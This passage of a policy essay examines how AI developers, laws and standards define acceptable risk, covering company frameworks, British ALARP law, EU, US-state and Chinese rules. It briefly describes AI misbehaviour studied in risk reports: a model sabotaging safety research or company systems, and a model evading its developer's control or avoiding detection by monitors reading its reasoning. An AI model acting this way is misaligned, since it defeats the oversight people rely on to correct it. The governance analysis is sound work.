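GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also noted that the change hadn't weakened any existing safeguards. They still thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without becoming more open. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new risk reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows too gradually to cause alarm, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. This is a particular danger if companies keep comparing their models with whatever is already on the market.

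Karnofsky argues that the old promise distorted Anthropic's assessments. If staff found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy could have required a pause that badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. Removing the promise should make it easier to admit that a model is dangerous. But relying on a marginal risk argument gives a company a different reason for bias, because the more capable and careless it thinks its rivals are, the more acceptable its own model looks.

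## Weighing benefits, and who decides

Deciding whether to release a model requires weighing the risk it adds against its benefits and the alternatives, so showing that the risk is small isn't enough. A large risk can be worth taking, as with an experimental drug for a dying patient. A small risk may not be, if a safer option offers the same benefit. For example, a firework that kills 1 spectator in 10 million isn't worth the risk if a light show would please the crowd just as well.

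AI developers make both kinds of claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about is low, which could be true even if the models were useless. Anthropic also has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and large enough benefits could justify high risks.

### What the frameworks do with benefits

Google uses "proportionality" to decide whether a safeguard has reduced risk enough. The safeguard should be proportionate to the risk's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Google admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

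Proportionality can mean stricter safeguards for bigger risks, which few people would object to, or it can mean that some safeguards aren't worth their drawbacks. Google uses the second sense when it says that stronger security for models skilled at hacking is probably not warranted, partly because of the "costs to innovation". For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends exceptional security despite those costs. Both judgements are defensible, but when Google finds a model's risk acceptable, an outsider can't tell whether the remaining risk is small or whether Google thought that reducing it further wasn't worth the drawbacks.

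Google weighs benefits more openly when it considers publishing a model's weights. It may apply less security than it recommends if it decides that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". It doesn't say whose benefits count. The risk that remains after safeguards must still be acceptable, which would be hard to show for a dangerous model whose safeguards anyone could remove.

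Anthropic aims to make the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". Its February 2026 risk report has about four pages on benefits and less than a page on the overall risk assessment and the risk-benefit determination combined. The benefits are those of Anthropic's "operating as a frontier AI company", such as making safer practices practical and informing the world about AI. These benefits come from the company's whole strategy, so they could help justify almost any model it built.

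Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives more specific examples. With help from Anthropic's model Claude, the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. Security staff used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. A worker in Colombia said Claude let them cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks.

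These benefits are real, but some of them might have happened without Anthropic. A developer that discounts its risks because rivals sell similar models should discount its benefits for the same reason. If a rival's model would have found 30,000 of those flaws, Anthropic's own contribution was 3,000. Counting only the added risks but all the benefits would make nearly any release look worthwhile. Anthropic requires an analysis of benefits when it relies on marginal risk, but doesn't specify what baseline to measure those benefits against.

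OpenAI mentions benefits only in general terms, and its framework has no test for weighing them against risks. Read literally, the framework forbids releasing a High model whose safeguards don't "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, even if the model could help cure many diseases. In practice, someone has to decide what is sufficient, and nothing stops that person from being more lenient with a very useful model. Anthropic's rule is looser, but it requires the company to write down its reasons.

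### As low as reasonably practicable

British law also weighs safety against expense and effort, but gives safety extra weight. In 1949 the Court of Appeal considered the death of a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said that an employer could leave a risk alone only if the money, time and trouble needed to avert it were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 now requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

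The two numerical limits set by HSE, the British safety regulator, divide risks into three regions:

- Unacceptable: the activity must stop or become safer, whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances.
- Tolerable: the activity may continue if the operator has taken every precaution whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.
- Broadly acceptable: HSE doesn't usually ask for more, although the operator must still take any precaution that is reasonably practicable.

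Suppose a factory stores toxic gas near 20 people. Each year there is a 1 in 20,000 chance of a leak that would kill them all, which puts each person's risk in the tolerable region. Over 30 years, the expected number of deaths is 20 × 30 ÷ 20,000, or 0.03. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, removing the whole risk is worth £60,000.

The table lists three precautions, each assessed separately. Under plain cost-benefit analysis, a precaution is justified if it costs less than the value of the safety it adds. The table's ALARP column treats a cost as grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times that value.

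| Precaution | Risk removed | Value | Cost | Cost ÷ value | Plain cost-benefit | ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas alarm | 50% | £30,000 | £20,000 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Second valve | 90% | £54,000 | £135,000 | 2.5 | No | Yes |
| Moving the tank | 100% | £60,000 | £1.2 million | 20 | No | No |

HSE has no fixed factor. In evidence to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, it suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

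The upper limit also affects the decision. If the yearly chance of a leak were 1 in 2,000 and moving the tank were the only remedy, the move would be worth £600,000 but cost £1.2 million. Under plain cost-benefit analysis, the tank would stay, and the neighbours would face five times the risk that HSE tolerates. HSE would expect the factory to move the tank or stop storing the gas.

The £135,000 for the valve would prevent more deaths if the owner spent it on, say, road safety, but an owner who doesn't buy the valve will probably keep the money. The extra weight on safety also partly allows for the owner taking the profit while the neighbours bear the risk.

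### No duty to go further

None of the three companies' frameworks contains a general duty like ALARP. The safeguards Google describes are "limited to" those needed to bring the risk to an acceptable level, though Google may go further for other reasons. OpenAI expects to keep improving its safeguards but doesn't promise to adopt any particular improvement once the safeguards are sufficient.

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for reducing risk further. It reports its progress and tries not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it, but it calls the goals "not hard commitments". Its promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard, if the cost is similar or lower, comes closest to ALARP. HSE similarly starts by asking whether an operator follows good practice in its industry. But ALARP can require a precaution that no competitor has adopted,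 or one that costs more than the current method.

Suppose a developer accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and an extra filter would halve that chance. The frameworks generally wouldn't oblige the developer to add the filter, even if it were free. Under ALARP, with a death valued at $13 million and a factor of 10, the developer should pay up to $650,000 a year for it.

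If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, that figure would be $65 million. ALARP therefore still requires a probability, which is the number AI developers find hardest to estimate. It is most useful for cheap precautions, because a developer can see that a free filter is worth having without knowing exactly how large the risk is.

### Accepting options instead of risks

In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues argued that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks. Each option brings some risk along with its costs and benefits. No level of risk is acceptable in itself, because the best choice depends on what else is available.

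Some people would release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if the only alternative were never to release it. But if three months' work on monitoring would cut that chance to 1 in 10,000 and lose very little of the benefit, releasing the model today would be hard to defend, even though the risk of doing so is the same.

Under AI frameworks, developers mostly judge whether one proposed release passes. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can suggest "alternative deployment conditions" when it finds the safeguards insufficient, but a plan that passes doesn't have to be compared with a safer one. This is a serious gap, because a developer could nearly always delay a release by three months or limit it to fewer customers.

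A comparison of options depends on who draws up the list, and a developer could make its plan look good by comparing it only with a reckless rival's. A fixed limit on risk is cruder but harder to manipulate. Fischhoff and his colleagues examined expert judgement, comparison with risks people have accepted in the past, and formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis. They concluded that none of these is enough on its own, and that choosing a method involves a choice of values.

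### Gains for some and risks for others

Suppose a chemical plant would be worth £100 to each of a million people in a city, but would expose 1,000 people living beside it to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The total gain is £100 million. The expected loss is one death, or £2 million at the value used earlier. By a simple sum, the plant should be built even if the people beside it get nothing.

Hansson rejects this kind of sum in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), because a benefit to one person doesn't cancel a risk to another. He presumes that nobody may expose other people to risk. Applied strictly, this would forbid driving, so he allows exchanges of risk, such as drivers endangering each other. An exchange can also be indirect, as when someone who never drives depends on ambulances and deliveries. Hansson concludes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure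 is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

An engineered pandemic could kill a farmer who has never used a chatbot as easily as a shareholder in the company whose model helped cause it. Developers can answer that AI already benefits people who never chose it. According to Anthropic, an aid team in Burkina Faso used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. This helps to show that the system works to the advantage of people there, but it doesn't show that the system is fair, because they have no say in the risks and no share in the profits.

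Hansson's test also lacks a precise way to tell where one system of risk-taking ends, or which alternative a person's advantage should be measured against. A developer could treat every release as part of a single system, AI as a whole, and claim that this system will eventually benefit everyone.

Consent would be a clearer test. Customers can agree to a company's terms, but they can't agree on behalf of everyone else a pandemic might kill. If each of those people had to consent, one refusal would block a model.

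The usual reply is that nobody could act under such a rule. It would ban aeroplanes from flying over houses, and probably candles in blocks of flats. Refusing also harms people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, anyone who vetoed AI would impose a risk of death on the sick.

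This is a good argument against giving everyone a veto, but it doesn't show that developers should decide by themselves. The forecast of benefits is also disputed, and it comes from Amodei, whose company sells AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Societies usually choose something between a universal veto and no say at all, letting regulators, courts or elected governments decide on behalf of the people at risk.

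### Who decides at each company

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive, or someone he designates | The board |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, usually with outside feedback | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named for ordinary decisions |
| Google | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | "The appropriate governance function" | Nobody named |

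OpenAI makes its chief executive responsible for "accepting any residual risks". He or his designate appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The quality of the group's advice also depends on the staff who do the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

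At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a risk report after the two executives have approved it. The board and the trust must approve it themselves only when marginal risk plays a major role. The trust can request an outside review, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted report. Reviewers and employees can object to a release but can't stop it. The board could presumably stop one by using its ordinary powers over the chief executive, though the policy doesn't make this a step in the process.

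Google's framework refers to an "appropriate governance function", clearly defined responsibilities and "escalation procedures", but it doesn't name any person or committee. If a release went badly wrong, the public couldn't learn from the framework who had accepted the risk.

At all three companies, the people who decide whether the benefits are worth the risks work for a business that gains if they say yes. They may be scrupulous, but they still have a conflict of interest, and a judge who owned shares in one of the parties would have to withdraw from the case for the same reason, even if she were honest.

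### Proposals for outside decision-makers

The US government already blocks some releases. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Developers can't plan for criteria they don't know, and the public can't judge whether those criteria relate to safety.

In June, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing and to give the government legal authority to block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) adds that Amodei thought more aggressive regulation might be necessary later.

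According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei was proposing by November that the government be able to block training runs inside a company, as well as releases. An agency would set capability thresholds and stop models that reached them without matching safeguards. It would have to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh calls this close to "a license to train". On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published a proposal for shared limits on how capable AI may become, but Parekh notes that they give government no role in enforcing those limits.

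*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, describes a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would rely on private verifiers and the courts. The verifiers would monitor the most powerful models and report to a government AI centre at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

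Under either plan, a chief executive's approval would no longer be enough. The difference is clearest for training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Anthropic can currently end that delay whenever it likes, but under Amodei's plan an agency could extend it.

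An outside decision-maker would still need a standard, because "matching safeguards" doesn't specify how much risk may remain or whether a model's benefits can make up for it. Regulators are also biased, since officials who approve a harmful drug can expect a scandal, while few people notice the patients who died waiting for a good one. This gives safety extra weight, much as ALARP does, except that nobody has openly chosen how much.

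Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under that formula, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is cost-benefit analysis, but it would give developers a reason to add a cheap filter even when their frameworks don't require one. Mowshowitz agrees that liability should stay but thinks it isn't enough, because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

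None of this is likely to become law quickly. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Even if Congress adopted them, an American agency would be accepting risks on behalf of people in other countries, such as Burkina Faso, who cannot vote in American elections.

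## What laws and technical standards require

Unlike aviation rules, none of the main laws on frontier AI sets a maximum level of risk for all developers. A law could instead make each developer set its own maximum and keep to it, or just make developers publish what they do.

| Law or code | Who sets the acceptable level | Main duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems) | In practice, the provider | Reduce risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable" | National authorities |
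| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most advanced models) | Nobody named | "Assess and mitigate" systemic risks | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, with a written justification | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | The Commission's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Publish a framework and comply with it | Attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | Publish a detailed framework and comply with it | Attorney general and a new state office |
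| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | The developer | Publish a framework and follow it | The state, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

### Europe's "acceptable" risk

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). Aven rejected this narrow definition because it leaves out how much anyone knows about the probability.

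Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. It requires that the risk left after safeguards "is judged to be acceptable". This wording is almost the same as Lowrance's, and it also doesn't specify who makes the judgment. In practice, the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, makes it.

The Act does limit the provider's discretion. The provider must design out risks as far as is "technically feasible", which on a literal reading is stricter than ALARP because it makes no allowance for cost. But another paragraph refers to "an appropriate balance", so regulators will probably allow some weighing of costs. The provider must also test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" that it sets in advance, which are the closest the Act comes to a numerical limit. For example, a company selling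 software that reads X-rays might have to specify the highest rate of missed tumours it will allow.

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's first draft of the Act unworkable and supported amendments that would bring in reasonableness, cost-benefit analysis and guidance from regulators. The draft required "any" residual risk to be acceptable, but the final text covers only the "relevant" residual risk from each hazard. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading the Act in light of older principles, including ALARP. This would give courts a familiar test, but the British version of ALARP also includes a fixed upper limit on risk, and the Act does not set one.

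None of this applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for most stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly to have technical standards ready first.

The Act sets separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. Their developers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*), but the article doesn't specify how much they must reduce those risks. On a literal reading, cutting a risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 101 would count as mitigating it. Developers can rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply, or try to persuade the Commission that another method is adequate.

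### How the Code decides whether a developer may proceed

The Code is voluntary, but most of the leading Western developers have signed it. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

Under that chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a developer preparing to release a model identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again.

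In its analysis, the developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it can do so in words, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high", one of the Code's examples. The developer decides what is acceptable using its own risk tiers, which it must base mainly on what a model can do. It must also justify how its use of the tiers "ensures" that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.

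Unlike the American state laws, the Code requires a developer to find a model's risks acceptable before it may continue to develop, release or use the model. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or recall the model, as necessary. However, the developer writes the criterion for acceptable risk.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that developers choose their own level of risk under the Code. It thinks the important protection is that they choose beforehand, so they can't relax the criterion when a release is near. This helps less than it seems to, because a developer can update its framework at any time if it records how and why, and the chapter sets no waiting period before the new version applies. The AI Office does receive every update in full within five business days, so a suspicious change just before a launch would be on record.

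The Code also requires a framework to be "state-of-the-art", so a company whose methods lag well behind its rivals' is in breach even if it follows its own rules. But if all the leading developers accept too much risk, a company can match them and still accept too much. The Code's security commitment reflects the reasoning of marginal risk, since it doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

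### California: keep the promise you publish

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The law works mainly by requiring developers to publish documents. A large developer must "write, implement, and comply with" a framework and post it on its website, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. It must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

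The law requires developers to comply with their frameworks as well as publish them, so a developer that promises certain tests and skips them has broken the law. But the framework only has to describe how the developer approaches a list of subjects, such as capability thresholds and safeguards. A developer could therefore describe a high tolerance for risk and still comply.

Another objection, made in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), is that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These may not reveal skipped tests, which are easy to hide.

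### New York's lost ban

The first version of New York's RAISE Act went much further. It prohibited large developers from releasing any frontier model that would pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The standard had no numerical threshold, but it was set outside the company, so a developer could have followed its own framework exactly and still broken the law.

The law firm Cooley reports that the amended act removes that ban, along with a requirement for yearly independent audits. The text published by the New York State Senate repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that has no such prohibition. The legislature's opening findings do say that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but findings explain why legislators passed a law, and nobody can be fined for ignoring them.

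While the amendment was pending, Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that a duty to put safeguards in place before release is "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe the risks.

The version that takes effect in January 2027 is still somewhat stricter than California's. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, including how it defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will collect reports and can make further rules. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include cases where a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Members of the public can't sue under the act.

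### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, addresses ARI's objection about checking. It made Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028 or, for a developer that grows large enough later, 90 days after it qualifies. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, auditors must have access to everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents.

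Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to show that the processes work as intended. This is a large improvement on trust alone, because an auditor could discover that a developer ran only half the tests it had promised, or that a monitoring system was switched off for a month.

The auditor checks whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. If a framework accepts a 1 in 100 yearly chance of catastrophe and the developer stays within it, the auditor could still find no violations. Similarly, an accountant can certify that a company has reported its debts correctly even when those debts are about to ruin it.

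### What NIST and ISO mean by managing risk

Legislators often leave technical detail to standards bodies, so the missing level of risk might be in the standards. It isn't there either.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. Its definition of "safe", taken from an international technical specification, is that a system doesn't, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Whoever applies the definition chooses the conditions, so a chatbot could count as safe on the condition that nobody tries to jailbreak it, even if a jailbreak would make it dangerous.

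NIST says that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its goals. It thinks tolerance depends too much on context for it to prescribe, and expects tolerance to change over time. But NIST does advise that development and deployment should stop when risk is unacceptable, and one of its examples is when "catastrophic risks are present". Several frontier developers say that their models may pose such risks, so a strict reader could conclude that NIST wants them to stop now. However, the same sentence allows developers to resume once they can manage the risks "sufficiently", and leaves them to decide what is sufficient.

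ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can get a certificate for meeting it. It requires them to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but doesn't supply the criteria. The certificate covers the management system and not the product, so a certified company could consistently make an unsafe product. Having to write down its criteria may still help a company notice that they are bad.

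A companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on AI risk based on a general risk management standard, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Under this definition, a lawsuit or a failed product launch is a risk in the same sense as an injured customer. Organisations can and should make avoiding harm to the public one of their objectives, but the definition still takes the organisation's point of view, unlike safety law, which starts from the people who might get hurt.

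### The unfinished European standards

This is one reason why Europe is writing its own standards for the AI Act. The draft on risk management, EN 18228, explicitly does not cover the risks that organisations themselves face. According to *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, providers must set "objective criteria" for deciding which risks they can accept, but the draft does not itself set any acceptable levels of risk. The Act does not define "acceptable" either, so that decision is left to the provider.

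The word "objective" might still limit which criteria a provider can use. A criterion like "low enough in management's opinion" could hardly qualify, so the provider may have to name something that another person could check. The wording could change, since DIN was collecting public comments on the draft until 11 November 2026.

A separate standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along and became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Authorities presume that a provider that follows a harmonised standard of this kind meets the legal requirements the standard covers. These standards are for high-risk systems, so developers of frontier models still rely mainly on the Code.

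### China

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* is a non-binding document that a national standards committee published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It covers many of the same risks as Western frameworks, including AI assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control over AI. It proposes sorting risks into five grades, from low to extremely serious, according to where a system operates, how capable it is and how many people use it. The grades help officials decide where to focus their scrutiny, but they don't set limits, and the framework gives no probability of harm at which a developer should stop.

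Chinese regulators do set numerical requirements for chatbots offered to the public. Under a technical standard from February 2024, which they use in vetting these chatbots, testers must ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. It can therefore fail to refuse at most 1 in 20, the same limit xAI once chose for itself. Most of the content the standard forbids is political, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful, so the figures are of little use for judging the risk of catastrophe. They do show that a state can impose a pass mark on an AI model when it cares enough about the result, although a pass mark on a test is much easier to set than a limit on harm.

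### A circle

The American state laws ask developers to define their own thresholds and then punish them for crossing the lines they drew. This can produce odd results. Suppose two developers each put a limit on the yearly chance of catastrophe in their frameworks:

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in its framework | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Risk of the model it releases | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200 |
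| Has it kept its promise? | No | Yes |

New York could fine the first developer but not the second, although the second developer's model is 250 times as dangerous. The first could have avoided the fine by raising its limit before the release. It would have had to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but the act doesn't require the justification to be good.

A careful lawyer would therefore advise a developer to promise little, or to promise it vaguely, since it is hard to prove that a company has failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The laws discourage this a little, because developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and anyone could read an embarrassingly weak framework. Whether embarrassment is enough of a deterrent probably depends on how much customers and staff care.

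Technical standards don't define how much risk is acceptable. New York's act requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry consensus best practices". But NIST leaves risk tolerance to the organisation, ISO tells the organisation to write its own risk criteria, and best practice is largely what the leading developers already do. A developer that consults all three must still rely on its own judgement. OpenAI says that its Frontier Governance Framework draws on ISO 42001, NIST's framework, industry best practice and frontier safety laws. The company promises to reduce systemic risks to "acceptable levels", but none of those sources specifies what those levels are.

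### Compliance documents and voluntary policies

OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own policy alongside the Frontier Governance Framework. In its announcement of 28 May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said it includes practices beyond what the law requires. The two frameworks differ in their severity thresholds and in other ways.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
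|---|---|---|
| Areas with levels or tiers | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, with the upper two close to High and Critical for biology, chemistry and hacking |
| Evading human control | A subject for research, with no threshold | Three tiers, described as exploratory |
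| Manipulation | Left out | Included, with an exploratory approach |
| When safeguards fall short | No release at High; development also halts at Critical | No release while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" |

The legal document is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. A model reaches the document's second tier for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably avoid detection, even when monitors read its reasoning. The framework has no comparable threshold. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, so the law seems to have made OpenAI define a threshold that its own policy had left for later.

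The voluntary policy is stricter about development. In it, OpenAI promises to halt work on a model rated Critical. The legal document instead says that OpenAI *may* approve continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable. This suggests that work would stop otherwise, but the document doesn't say so.

OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under California law. If it broke the promise to halt in its Preparedness Framework, it could therefore argue that it had broken only a voluntary policy. An attorney general might reply that the Preparedness Framework also counts, because New York's act defines a framework as a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and because OpenAI says the two documents "together" describe its practices. No court has settled the question.

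Anthropic made the same division when it published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it. The compliance framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control. The thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and AI research. The two documents also use "catastrophic" differently, because the statute covers much smaller disasters than the voluntary policy does, so what Anthropic means when it says that catastrophic risk is low depends on which document it is referring to.

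Companies have a good reason to keep voluntary policies separate from the documents the law requires. If every ambition in a voluntary policy could lead to a fine, they would soon stop publishing ambitions. But this separation means that the most interesting promises tend to end up in the documents the law is least likely to cover.

### Should the law leave the level open?

Legislatures have a good case for waiting before setting a number. Aviation regulators chose one in a billion after decades of accident records, and nobody has such records for frontier AI. A legislature that picked a number now might attach it to the wrong thing, such as a test that every model will pass within a year. Developers also revise their own policies faster than most legislatures could amend a law. In the meantime, publication laws provide evidence that a better law would need. From 2028, for example, New York's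 office will report each year on safety incidents and recommend changes to the act.

A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 quotes the *International AI Safety Report* on the risks of both acting early and waiting. Acting on limited evidence might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities advance suddenly.

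Those who want a risk level set now can argue that the immature science only makes risk hard to measure. How much risk the public should bear is a value judgement, as Lowrance pointed out, so a legislature could decide today that a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a disaster with thousands of deaths is too high, even if nobody can yet say whether a given model exceeds that figure. If the legislature doesn't set a level, the developers will, despite their conflict of interest.

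British safety law also shows that a regulator can set the acceptable level of risk while letting companies choose their methods. Offshore operators write their own safety cases, but the regulator has published limits on the risk to workers and can reject a case. This approach takes expert staff, which may be the most practical obstacle to using it for AI. When the EU's Code came out, the chairs of its safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

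A numerical limit that nobody can verify might do some harm, because officials could enforce it arbitrarily or companies could meet it with convenient estimates. This argument is much weaker against the ban that New York dropped, because courts routinely decide whether a driver or a manufacturer took an unreasonable risk, usually without needing a probability. Developers can fairly object that they wouldn't know in advance what a court would consider unreasonable, and that courts usually rule after the damage has occurred. Even so, the second developer in the example above would violate a vague external standard, although it meets its own precise one.

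In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, proposed a bill to make the line clearer. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would have the new state office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would consult academics, civil society and developers, and review the standards every year. If the bill became law, officials would have until 1 July 2028 to decide what level of risk is "unreasonable".

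## How the standards are applied in published verdicts

Laws let developers decide what level of risk is acceptable, and developers rarely define that level in advance. Their published verdicts on particular models give a better idea of the standard they apply.

### "Very low but not negligible"

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, assesses the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. The report excludes cases where people deliberately use a model to do harm. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It used the same words for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according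 to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Anthropic uses two situations to show what affects the likelihood of harm. If models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed all the models' work, it would consider serious harm "very unlikely". If models did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it would consider such harm "highly plausible". Opus 4.6 was somewhere in between. Anthropic's staff used it heavily, and it could do many tasks that take a human specialist hours, though not always reliably. The two situations show what Anthropic worries about, but they don't specify what probability "very low" means.

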